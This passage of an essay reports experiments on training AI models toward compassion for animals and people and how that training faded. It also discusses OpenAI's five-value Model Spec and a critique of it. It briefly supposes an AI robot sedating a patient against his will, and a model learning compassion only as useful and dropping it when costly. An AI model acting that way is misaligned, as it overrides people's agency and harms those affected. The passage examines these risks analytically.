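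Much of the training's effect did not last. After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals, the model trained on documents scored 47.9 per cent and the other model scored 41.7. After 5,000 examples, the scores were 52.2 and 51.7, and the difference was no longer significant. The other model's score had risen, possibly because it had become better at answering questions generally, but the document-trained model had lost about a third of its original score. Byrnes expects unrewarded desires to fade in a brain-like AGI too, though that would be a very different kind of system.

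Compassion may last longer under other conditions. The greater compassion towards people survived a round of further training, and training by ratings instead of examples did not reduce the scores for animals. Tice and colleagues reported in 2025 that values learned from documents survived later training in experiments that started with a base model. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think their result may differ because they started with a tuned model in the experiment where the advantage disappeared.

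It is also unclear what the model learned. The documents presented kindness as efficient and innovative but never said that anyone ought to care about animals, so the model may have learned that compassion is useful. That belief would stop protecting animals when compassion seemed to require a sacrifice, a case that Byrnes's condition "when it's costless" leaves out. A stricter test would ask the model to choose between a profitable plan that hurts many animals and kinder plans that earn less.

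### Care as one value among five

OpenAI has given care a limited place in its Model Spec, the official description of how its models should behave. The company revised the document on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values in situations their instructions do not cover. Zeng's group turns to empathy to address the same problem. OpenAI's solution is five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

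Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". Care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. A calm nurse who shared none of her patients' pain could do all of this. The definition describes good conduct and does not require affective empathy or even compassion, though a compassionate nurse might find it easier to meet.

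The other values address several of the dangers of strong sympathy. A hospital robot that followed them would not sedate a patient against his will to make him comfortable, because that would override his intentions and his agency. An honest robot would not comfort a sad user with a falsehood. These values would restrain sympathy much as Byrnes and Carlsmith propose. Making faithfulness the foundation has its own risk, because a model devoted to the people who instruct it might neglect everyone else. Paying attention to the people affected and minimising harm are meant to prevent this.

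A published list of values does not show that a model has them, or how it will act when they conflict. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec with the old one, considers them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.
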